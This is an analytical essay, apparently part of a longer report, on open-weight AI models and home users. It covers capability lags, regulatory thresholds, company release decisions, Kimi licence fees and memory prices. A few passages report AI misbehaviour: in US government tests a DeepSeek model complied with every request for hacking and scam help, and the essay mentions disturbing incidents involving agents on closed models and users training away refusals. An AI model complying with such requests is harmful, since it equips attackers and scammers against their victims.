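In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming card could run models as good as the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch drew one trend line through the best scores of models that fit on such a card and another through the best scores of any model, then measured the average time between the lines. The gap was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and between six and eight months on two other measures. On LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, it was 12.4 months.

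Epoch AI thinks small open models are more likely to be tuned for particular benchmarks, so the gap in everyday use may be greater than test scores suggest. The longer gap on LM Arena may be a sign of this. Tunguz's figures for programming also fit. Qwen3.6 27B scored 77.2 percent on a standard test of software repairs, close to Claude Sonnet 4.6's 79.6 percent. But one programmer in the discussion compared the 35-billion-weight Qwen to a junior colleague who needs a lot of guidance, and estimated that it made work five times faster, compared with 15 times for Claude Opus.

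Epoch AI had not published a newer estimate for gaming cards by late November 2026. The more recent entries in its *Open-weight models* cover open models of any size, most of which need servers. In May 2026 it estimated that open models lagged the best closed models by four months on average.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the lag differently, by finding the first publicly available closed model to have reached an open model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. These lags apply to companies with servers, not to home users.

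In *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026) makes a more cautious forecast for home computers than Epoch AI's trend suggests. He expects a 32 GB gaming card to match GLM 5.2, a large Chinese open model released in June 2026, in roughly 18 months. On one set of hacking tests, GLM 5.2 was about as good as the closed Claude Opus 4.6 from February. If Osman is right, and the match holds for other abilities, a gaming card would reach that level almost two years after the closed frontier did. He is an enthusiast for local AI, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate the wait. Six months to two years seems a reasonable range for the lag.

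### A limit on computing power or a limit on ability

A law could restrict a model's publication based on the computing power used to train it, which is how the American state laws decide whom their duties cover, or on what the model can do. The two rules might cover much the same models at first, but over a few years they would treat home users very differently.

Epoch AI estimates that the computing needed to train a model to a given ability falls about sixfold each year. Suppose a law barred anyone from publishing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations. At that rate, a developer could match a model trained at the limit with about 1.7 × 10^25 operations a year later, and with about 4.6 × 10^23 after three years, which is less than Meta used for the 8B version of Llama 3.1. The developer could legally publish the new model, so home users would keep getting better models, and the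 law might never affect anything that fits on their computers.

Suppose instead that the law barred anyone from publishing a model as capable as the best of December 2026. Models that run on a gaming card would reach that level between June and December 2027 on Epoch AI's estimate, or perhaps a year later on Osman's forecast. Publishers would have to withhold them from then on, so home users could keep the models they had but would get no better ones.

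For public safety, though, a limit on ability works better than a limit on computing power. A model that can help somebody make a pathogen isn't safer because its developer trained it with less computing power, and a version that runs on a laptop is available to more people. A limit on computing power would only delay the spread of such an ability. The delay might be valuable because it would give defenders time to prepare, but people who think some abilities should never be public need a limit on ability. They also have to accept that this limit will eventually apply to small models.

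Lawmakers could soften an ability limit by confining it to specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons. A hobbyist who writes horror stories would then lose nothing, though a programmer might, because skill at repairing software is hard to separate from skill at breaking into it. Lawmakers could also raise the limit as the best closed models improve. If the limit stayed six months behind those models, and models that run on a gaming card stayed a year behind, the limit would never apply to the gaming-card models.

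### Whether to limit the largest releases

Both sides agree that nobody can recall published weights, even if the developer later discovers that the model helps people carry out attacks. Because of this risk, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes opening models in stages as developers show that the models are safe.

The companies behind the July letter on Nvidia's website acknowledge the risk but oppose a ban. They argue that closed models aren't inherently safe, because attackers can breach them and they can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect. If society depends on a few closed models, each is a single point of failure. This is a good argument. As Tech Policy Press observes, some of the most disturbing incidents so far involved agents using closed models, including OpenAI's and Anthropic's.

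The signatories are less convincing when they ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is a sensible way to regulate a product its maker can withdraw, but by the time someone demonstrates harm from an open-weight model, it is already on thousands of disks. The signatories also want organisations to reserve frontier-scale models for frontier problems and use smaller, specialised ones for everything else. That is sound advice about costs, but it also suggests that most home use doesn't depend on the release of frontier-scale models.

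In its statement of the same month, Anthropic called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Instead of a ban, it wants mandatory safety tests before the release of any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Less capable models would be exempt. Its main example of why testing matters is that a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Anthropic accepts that testing would have to be global to work, so China would have to take part.

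Anthropic sells access to closed models and would gain if open ones became rarer. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), critics such as David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, argue that scrutiny of open models could become regulatory capture, with safety rules that mainly protect the largest companies. Anthropic's proposed test would also cover its own models, which weakens that suspicion. But a closed company whose model failed could add monitoring, block some requests and try again, while a company that wanted to publish weights might have to give up the release.

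Suitable tests are also scarce. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open models released since the start of 2025. Only one had gone through all four kinds of evaluation the paper recommends, and most had gone through none. This supports the case for better testing, but a law requiring it tomorrow would go beyond what most developers do now.

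Opponents of limits doubt that they would work. In *Model Panic*, R Street, a free-market think tank, asks whether restricting one provider controls a capability or only decides who can get it easily. If a Chinese company will publish a similar model in a few months, an American limit achieves little. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that American rules penalising open weights would favour closed systems at home and give other countries the lead in open models.

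A few months can matter in cybersecurity, though. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models were as good at hacking as closed models from four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. During that gap, the closed companies can watch for misuse and defenders can repair software before open models catch up. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the open model GLM 5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks, at roughly $1,000 each, before users received the updates.

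CNAS is harder to place on either side, since it has written about the dangers of open weights and of losing access to them, and someone could consistently worry about both. Its July article argues that Beijing will find openness and security harder to reconcile as Chinese models approach the frontier, because open releases may spread powerful abilities beyond its control. In August another article from CNAS (2026) described American government tests in which a DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. CNAS's *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, published in October, examined what countries that rely on open weights stand to lose if the supply closes.

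Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the American government should make developing safer open models a national priority. Home users would probably like this proposal best, provided some of the models were small, because it would add to the models they can download without taking any away.

For now, home users would lose mainly some indirect benefits under a limit on models the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro. They could eventually lose more under a testing rule like Anthropic's, depending on what counts as "sufficiently capable". If regulators fixed that level at today's frontier, the publisher of a model for gaming cards might have to pay for and pass tests within a year or two. Home users therefore have more reason to argue about whether the level rises over time than about whether Moonshot's next 2.8-trillion-weight model is released.

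## Release decisions, licences and prices: where firms and home users part

The models companies release, and the terms they set, are better evidence of their interests than what they write to legislators, because a company gives up more by publishing a model it could have sold than by signing a letter in favour of open weights. By that evidence, firms and home users want much the same thing from small models but nearly opposite things from the market for memory chips.

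### What eight companies published

The table gives examples of releases from 2025 and 2026, not a full list. Sizes are total weights, in billions (B) or trillions (T).

| Company | Weights published | Kept closed |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Llama 4 (109B and 400B), Muse Glimmer (30B), Muse Spark Open (816B) | The first Muse Spark models |
| OpenAI | gpt-oss (20B and 120B) | Its main GPT models |
| Google | Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | Gemini |
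| Microsoft | Phi-4 (14B) and smaller versions | Its MAI models |
| Nvidia | Nemotron (up to 253B in 2025) | No comparable closed model |
| Amazon | Ergo | Nova |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 (0.6B to 235B), Qwen3.6 (27B and 35B) | Its most advanced Qwen models |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2 (1T), K3 and K3.1 Pro (2.8T) | None of these for more than two weeks |

Most of these companies have published a model that home users can run, though several kept their best models private. OpenAI's smaller gpt-oss model and Google's 27B Gemma fit on good gaming cards, and neither takes much business away from GPT or Gemini. Moonshot has gone furthest in publishing its best models, but almost nobody can run its main ones at home. A company's openness with its strongest model is therefore a poor guide to how much it helps home users.

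The EU AI Act gives companies another reason to publish small models rather than large ones, because its exemption for open models does not cover frontier models, as Constantin (2026) points out in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

The number of releases can also mislead, because it doesn't show how large or how good a company's models are. Hugging Face calls Nvidia the strongest contributor among the big technology companies, based on growth in repositories, the folders that hold a model's files. But a repository may contain only a compressed copy of an existing model.

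Even Moonshot offers new models only through its own platform for a short time before publishing the weights. It launched Kimi K3 there on July 16, 2026, according to the newsletter Interconnected, and published the weights eleven days later. For K3.1 Pro, in the autumn, the gap was about twelve days.

### Meta closes its models and opens them again

Meta's policy has changed direction twice since Mark Zuckerberg's 2024 essay in favour of open models. In April 2025 the company published two Llama 4 models, which disappointed many developers. It also announced a much larger version, Behemoth, but did not publish it. Critics accused Meta of manipulating test results, and a former executive denied that the company had trained its models on the test questions (Fortune, 2026).

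That June, Meta agreed to pay $14.3 billion for a 49 percent non-voting stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer. Fortune dates Meta's turn away from open models to this deal.

At the end of July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because superintelligence would bring new risks (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). On an earnings call the same day, he said that some models were getting too big for most other people to use, and that sharing them might mainly help competitors.

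Home users could accept the point about size, since they can't run such models either. But a company that withholds a large model because of competitors might also withhold a small one, if it were good enough to be worth copying.

In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's new laboratory, and kept it closed. People could use it in Meta's app and website, and selected partners got a private preview. According to Fortune (2026), this made it even less open than rivals' paid models. It did well on health questions and on tasks combining text and images but fell short in coding, according to *Life After Llama*.

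Meta planned from the start to release a version of Muse Spark under an open licence, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark, first AI model under Alexandr Wang* (2026). But anyone who wanted a downloadable successor to Llama 4 had to wait sixteen months.

Meta released the successor, Muse Glimmer, on August 10, 2026, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows commercial use. The model has 30 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026). Chan (2026), in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, describes it as light enough for a personal computer. By Epoch AI's formula, it would need about 25 GB of memory at 4 bits per weight, slightly more than a 24 GB gaming card has, so it would need a high-end computer.

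Zuckerberg published a long essay the same day, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which includes a version of the home tinkerer. He credits great inventions to brothers in a bicycle shop, a bookbinder's apprentice and a "kid in a garage", and he wants a balance of power that favours individuals. He argues that a person with the only superintelligent lawyer could win in court even when wrong, but that justice would improve if everybody had one. He makes the same argument about cybersecurity.

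In 2025 he gave superintelligence as his reason for caution about publishing models, but by 2026 he was using it to argue for spreading AI as widely as possible. These views are consistent, because a company can give people access to a model without giving them its weights. Most of the essay's examples involve this kind of access. Meta would provide a personal agent free to billions of people and auction extra computing power to those who want more. The kid in the garage would then be a customer of Meta, which could change the agent overnight.

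The essay also lists requests to government. Zuckerberg wanted lower American barriers to open models, according to Reuters' *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Chan reports that he also defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe". Home users would gain from both lower barriers and distillation.

In *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, an analyst at Constellation Research attributes Meta's return to open weights to demand from customers who face rising bills for using AI and want control of their models. The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits Meta's plan from April.

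On September 2 Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 and would not say whether it would publish the weights, according to Constantin. Six weeks later it released Muse Spark Open, the promised open version of the earlier Muse Spark 1.2. So home users got the older model while the newer one's status was still undecided.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) defends the freedom to run advanced models anywhere, "including at home", and recommends two Apple Mac Studio desktops with 512 GB of memory each. At 8 bits each, the model's 816 billion weights take up 816 GB of the combined 1,024 GB. The model uses 42 billion weights, or 42 GB, for each token. A Mac Studio can read 1,200 GB a second, so the pair could produce nearly 29 tokens a second even if only one machine worked at a time.

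That would be fast enough for almost anybody, but few people could afford it. In 2025 Apple charged about $9,500 for the previous generation's Mac Studio with this much memory, so two would have cost about $19,000. Somebody with a strong interest and a good salary might buy them, but the student in Marc Andreessen's 2023 essay would be better off with Muse Glimmer.

### What a company gains by giving weights away

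Wider use of open weights could raise Nvidia's chip sales, as Shepard (2026) notes in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. A home user who buys a gaming card is also an Nvidia customer, but a minor one. In the three months to October 2025, the company's data-centre business brought in $51.2 billion and its gaming business $4.3 billion.

Cloud companies can rent out an open model without paying to train it. On the day Meta released Muse Spark Open, the weights were available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Hugging Face. A model as large as Kimi K3 suits these companies best, because few customers are likely to run it on their own equipment, according to analysts in Reuters' *Exclusive-China's Moonshot in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*. The cloud company earns nothing more from someone who downloads a small model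 and runs it on a laptop.

Some companies also give models away to put pressure on rivals. Suppose a rival sells a million tokens for $10 and spends $4 producing them. If somebody publishes an equally good model and hosts offer it for $6, the rival must cut its price or lose customers. The publisher can afford this if it earns its money elsewhere.

Meta gets most of its money from advertising. According to *Meta Sparks A Price War*, this lets it subsidise its models in a way that companies that rely on subscriptions and access fees can't. Zuckerberg has complained that other labs charge "very high margins". A free model puts pressure on rivals when it is good enough. In October, Moonshot's K3.1 Pro scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one independent index, as Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*.

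Home users benefit from such a price war as customers, but they can't make it last. A company that publishes models to weaken its rivals has less reason to continue once it has overtaken them or has something valuable of its own to sell.

Young companies also publish weights to get developers to notice them. Moonshot kept its first Kimi model closed and got such a poor response that it published the weights of later ones, according to Interconnected. Americans gradually found that the models were good and cheap for coding, and K3 reached the front page of the *New York Times*. Moonshot was also short of computers and had to stop accepting new customers for a while after K3 came out, so it needed other companies to run the model too.

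This motive depends most on home users. People who test a new model on the day of release, compress it and argue about it on r/LocalLLaMA do work that the developer would otherwise have to pay for. But an established developer needs them less. Alibaba's models have more derivatives on Hugging Face than Google's and Meta's combined, but it has kept the most advanced version of Qwen exclusive to its own cloud.

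Investors can profit from both open and closed models. In 2023 a16z led a funding round for Mistral, which publishes the weights of many of its models. It has also invested in OpenAI, which keeps its best models closed, and in Thinking Machines, which builds on other companies' open weights. A firm with this portfolio gains from laws that restrict neither open nor closed developers, which is roughly what a16z asks for. Many home users would like OpenAI to publish more, but a16z has no obvious reason to ask it to.

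### Who has to pay under the Kimi licence

People who download a model must also accept its licence, and some licences now require large companies to pay, as Moonshot's does for Kimi K3, the model it trained further to make K3.1 Pro. Later versions may have different terms, since Moonshot changed them substantially between K2 and K3.

K2's licence added one condition to a standard open-source licence. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, had to display the name "Kimi K2". K3's licence has a similar rule and a new one about money. Willison (2026) notes in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* that Moonshot calls the result open weight, not open source.

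The new rule applies to any company that runs a "Model as a Service" business, which lets outsiders run or fine-tune a language model with real control over what goes into it. If the company and its affiliates together have more than $20 million in revenue over any twelve months, the company must make a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 for any commercial purpose.

The $20 million threshold applies to the whole corporate group's revenue, not just what it earns from Kimi. A host with $25 million in revenue would need an agreement even if only $1 million of it came from K3, while a startup with $5 million would not, even if it sold only access to K3. Interconnected calls the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models is already above it.

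Moonshot AI makes several exceptions. A product that builds K3 into particular features doesn't count as Model as a Service, and neither does a service that only forwards requests to another host. Purely internal use is exempt whatever the company's size, so a bank could run K3 for its own staff without paying. Companies that use K3 through Moonshot or one of its certified partners are also exempt.

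A home user who runs K3 privately therefore owes Moonshot nothing. They can fine-tune it, publish the result and even sell it, as long as they include the copyright notice. A freelancer can also use it for client work. Moonshot evidently wrote the licence with Amazon in mind rather than hobbyists.

But most home users can only use K3 on somebody else's computers, and those hosts do have to pay. In early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google, Moonshot was seeking up to 30 percent of their revenue from K3, according to the August Reuters report. A host that needs $7 per million tokens to cover its costs can charge $7 if it owes no fee, but it must charge $10 if Moonshot takes 30 percent.

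This weakens price competition among hosts, one of the main benefits of large open models for home users. Willison observed that on the day Moonshot published the weights, seven providers offered K3 through OpenRouter, and most charged the same price as Moonshot. The fee may be one reason, but one day's prices can't show that. Prices can also fall in other ways, as when Moonshot charged a third less for K3.1 Pro in October.

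The fee also applies to a hobbyist's own version of K3, because the rule covers derivative works. If someone fine-tunes K3 to write better horror stories, a large host still needs Moonshot's permission to sell access to that version.

Hosts can also pass on restrictions that aren't in the licence for the weights. Databricks, which sells access to Kimi models, forbids customers to use the models or their output to train anything that competes with them. The K3 licence has no such clause, so someone who runs K3 on their own servers may use its answers to train a small rival model, but someone who rents it from Databricks may not. Hobbyists and small groups, including some who make models for home computers, are the most likely to need rented access.

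The fee also makes it easier for the American government to restrict K3. When an American host only downloaded a file from China, a court might have treated the download as an exempt transfer of information. A host that signs a contract and shares its revenue is clearly doing business with a Chinese company, which the Commerce Department may have the power to block. Interconnected sums this up as "With revenue comes regulability". The few home users who download the weights would be less exposed to such restrictions than the many who rent access to the model.

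Other companies charge, as Moonshot does. TMTPost's *免费的代价* ("The price of free") describes how the Chinese companies Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax are using open licences to collect money abroad, each in a different way. Alibaba is seeking a share of revenue from major users of a new open model. Meta released Muse Spark Open with "limited commercial terms", which let many developers, but evidently not all, use it for free.

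Other developers still give their models away without such conditions. Alibaba Cloud's list of model licences, *开源模型协议条款说明*, shows that DeepSeek publishes its V4 models under the plain MIT licence, which has no revenue threshold. Moonshot's terms are therefore a business choice, and a home user who dislikes them can choose another model.

### Why memory got expensive

A free model is of little use to someone who can't afford the memory to run it. Memory got much more expensive from late 2025, mainly because of companies that build AI data centres.

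Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron make most of the world's computer memory. They sell ordinary memory for PCs and servers, faster memory for graphics cards, and high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor in a data-centre AI chip. Micron estimates that a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory takes about three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. So a manufacturer that moves silicon from ordinary to high-bandwidth memory gains about one gigabyte for every three it gives up.

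In October 2025 OpenAI announced preliminary agreements with Samsung and SK Hynix, with a target of 900,000 memory wafers a month, a large part of the industry's output. Between September and November, Samsung raised the price of a 32 GB module of ordinary memory by 60 percent, from $149 to $239. In February 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would nearly double in one quarter.

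In December 2025 Micron announced that it would close Crucial, the brand it had used to sell memory to consumers for almost thirty years. It said that AI data centres had increased demand and that it wanted to supply its larger customers in faster-growing markets.

Graphics cards followed in the summer of 2026, when Nvidia reportedly told the companies that build its cards that it would charge them more for memory (TechRadar, *Steam survey shows GPUs with 16GB are now the most popular*, 2026). Prices of Nvidia's newest gaming cards were expected to rise by up to 30 percent in South Korea, and its main competitor, AMD, was expected to raise prices too. TechRadar expected the shortage to last into 2027.

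The shortage affects cards with more than 8 GB most, according to Club386's *Steam Hardware Survey shows 16GB VRAM GPUs and eight-core CPUs* (2026). If the price of memory rises by $8 a gigabyte, an 8 GB card costs $64 more to make and a 24 GB card $192 more. Gamers can buy a card with less memory and turn down the picture quality. People who want to run a 27B model don't have that option, so the shortage is particularly bad for home users of AI.

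Prices also rose for reasons other than data centres. Memory makers had cut production after a glut in 2022 and 2023, so they had little to spare when demand rose. They were also phasing out DDR4, an older kind of memory that many home computers still use, which made it scarcer. Buyers who feared a shortage stocked up and made it worse. American tariffs raised some prices in the United States, but they can't explain the rises in South Korea.

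Graphics card prices also rose for reasons other than memory. TechRadar attributes the South Korean increases partly to the cost of the graphics chips. Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 5090, launched at $1,999 in January 2025 and soon sold for more, months before memory prices jumped. Data centres seem to have caused most of the rise in memory prices, as Micron's explanation suggests, but their share of the rise in card prices is unknown.

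Higher prices didn't stop people from buying better cards. The share of Steam's gamers with 16 GB of graphics memory nearly quadrupled from 6.8 percent in August 2025 to the following July. Part of that rise isn't real, because the survey had previously failed to identify some AMD cards properly. Only 36 percent had 16 GB or more by then, though the figure might have been higher without the shortage.

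The firms that defend open weights have different interests from home users in this market. Nvidia earns most of its money from data centres, and OpenAI, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta are among the companies that buy or rent the chips. No company that signed the July letter would gain by asking for less demand from data centres, and the computing power requested in the letter for startups and researchers would, if anything, increase that demand slightly. None of these firms is trying to hurt home users, and a law against open weights wouldn't make memory cheaper, because closed models need it just as much.

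### Who agrees with home users about what

The table compares home users with the four kinds of firm. A company can belong to more than one column. Google, for instance, develops models, rents out computers and designs chips.

| Question | Home users | Chip makers | Model developers | Cloud hosts | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models | Want more and better ones | Agreement: Nvidia publishes some | Agreement: most publish some | Indifference: they earn little when models run on laptops | Agreement: startups build on them |
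| Frontier-scale release | Gain indirectly | Agreement: it sells data-centre chips | Divided: Moonshot publishes, OpenAI doesn't | Agreement: customers must rent computers | Divided: a16z backs both kinds of developer |
| Licence terms | Want free private use and cheap hosting | Indifference: no stated position found | Agreement on private use, conflict over hosting fees | Agreement: they want low fees too | Divided: some of their companies pay, others collect |
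| Hardware prices | Want cheap memory | Conflict: data centres pay more | Conflict: they need the same memory | Conflict: they need the same memory | Mostly indifference: high prices help some of their companies and hurt others |
| Content filters | Some want none | Indifference: no stated position found | Partial conflict: Meta and Moonshot limit their models | Partial conflict: hosts can set their own rules | Indifference: a16z opposes legal duties, not voluntary filters |
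| Access to Chinese models | Many use them | Agreement: wider use sells chips | Divided: Chinese labs are their rivals | Agreement: three sought deals with Moonshot | Agreement: a16z signed the July letter |

The prices, licences and releases in these entries are matters of record, but the evidence for "indifference" is weaker. It often means only that a firm has no obvious stake and hasn't taken a public position, and the firm might take one if a bill forced it to choose.

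The conflict over content filters is smaller than it looks. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before it published K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent. Meta gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because it was publishing the weights.

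Home users can train away a refusal, but they can't easily restore knowledge that a model never learned. Moonshot's method is therefore harder to undo. It is also better targeted, because someone who wants a horror story doesn't need lessons on breaking into networks, though a hobbyist interested in computer security would have more reason to complain.

Support for Chinese models among the firms comes mainly from their customers. By August, Chinese open models were starting to win over American businesses (Nolan, 2026). A chip maker's support could weaken if those models moved to other companies' chips. The Chinese company Huawei has announced that its AI chips can run K3.1 Pro, according to TechNode. For now, an American who rents the model is probably using Nvidia's chips.

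Advocates can fairly reply to this comparison that allies need to agree only on the rule under debate. Senator Hawley's bill to ban imports of Chinese AI has nothing to do with the price of memory. Nvidia can oppose it to sell chips, Microsoft to keep its customers, and a hobbyist to keep a Qwen model on a laptop. The companies' different motives do not harm the hobbyist, and most political coalitions work like this.

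I find this reply convincing for a ban on files, where the relevant rows of the table show broad agreement. It is less convincing for a limit on frontier-scale release, because chip makers and cloud hosts would lose sales directly, while most home users would lose some indirect benefits, part of which Moonshot's fee may already have reduced. The two groups might still oppose the same bill, but they would accept very different compromises. A limit that rose over time and never covered models that run on gaming cards would satisfy many home users without addressing Nvidia's main objection.

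The reply also justifies less than some advocates need. A firm can tell a legislator "home users and we both oppose this ban" and need only be right about the ban. But claiming to speak *for* home users implies that the firm would also raise their other concerns, and the companies have little reason to mention memory prices or hosting fees.
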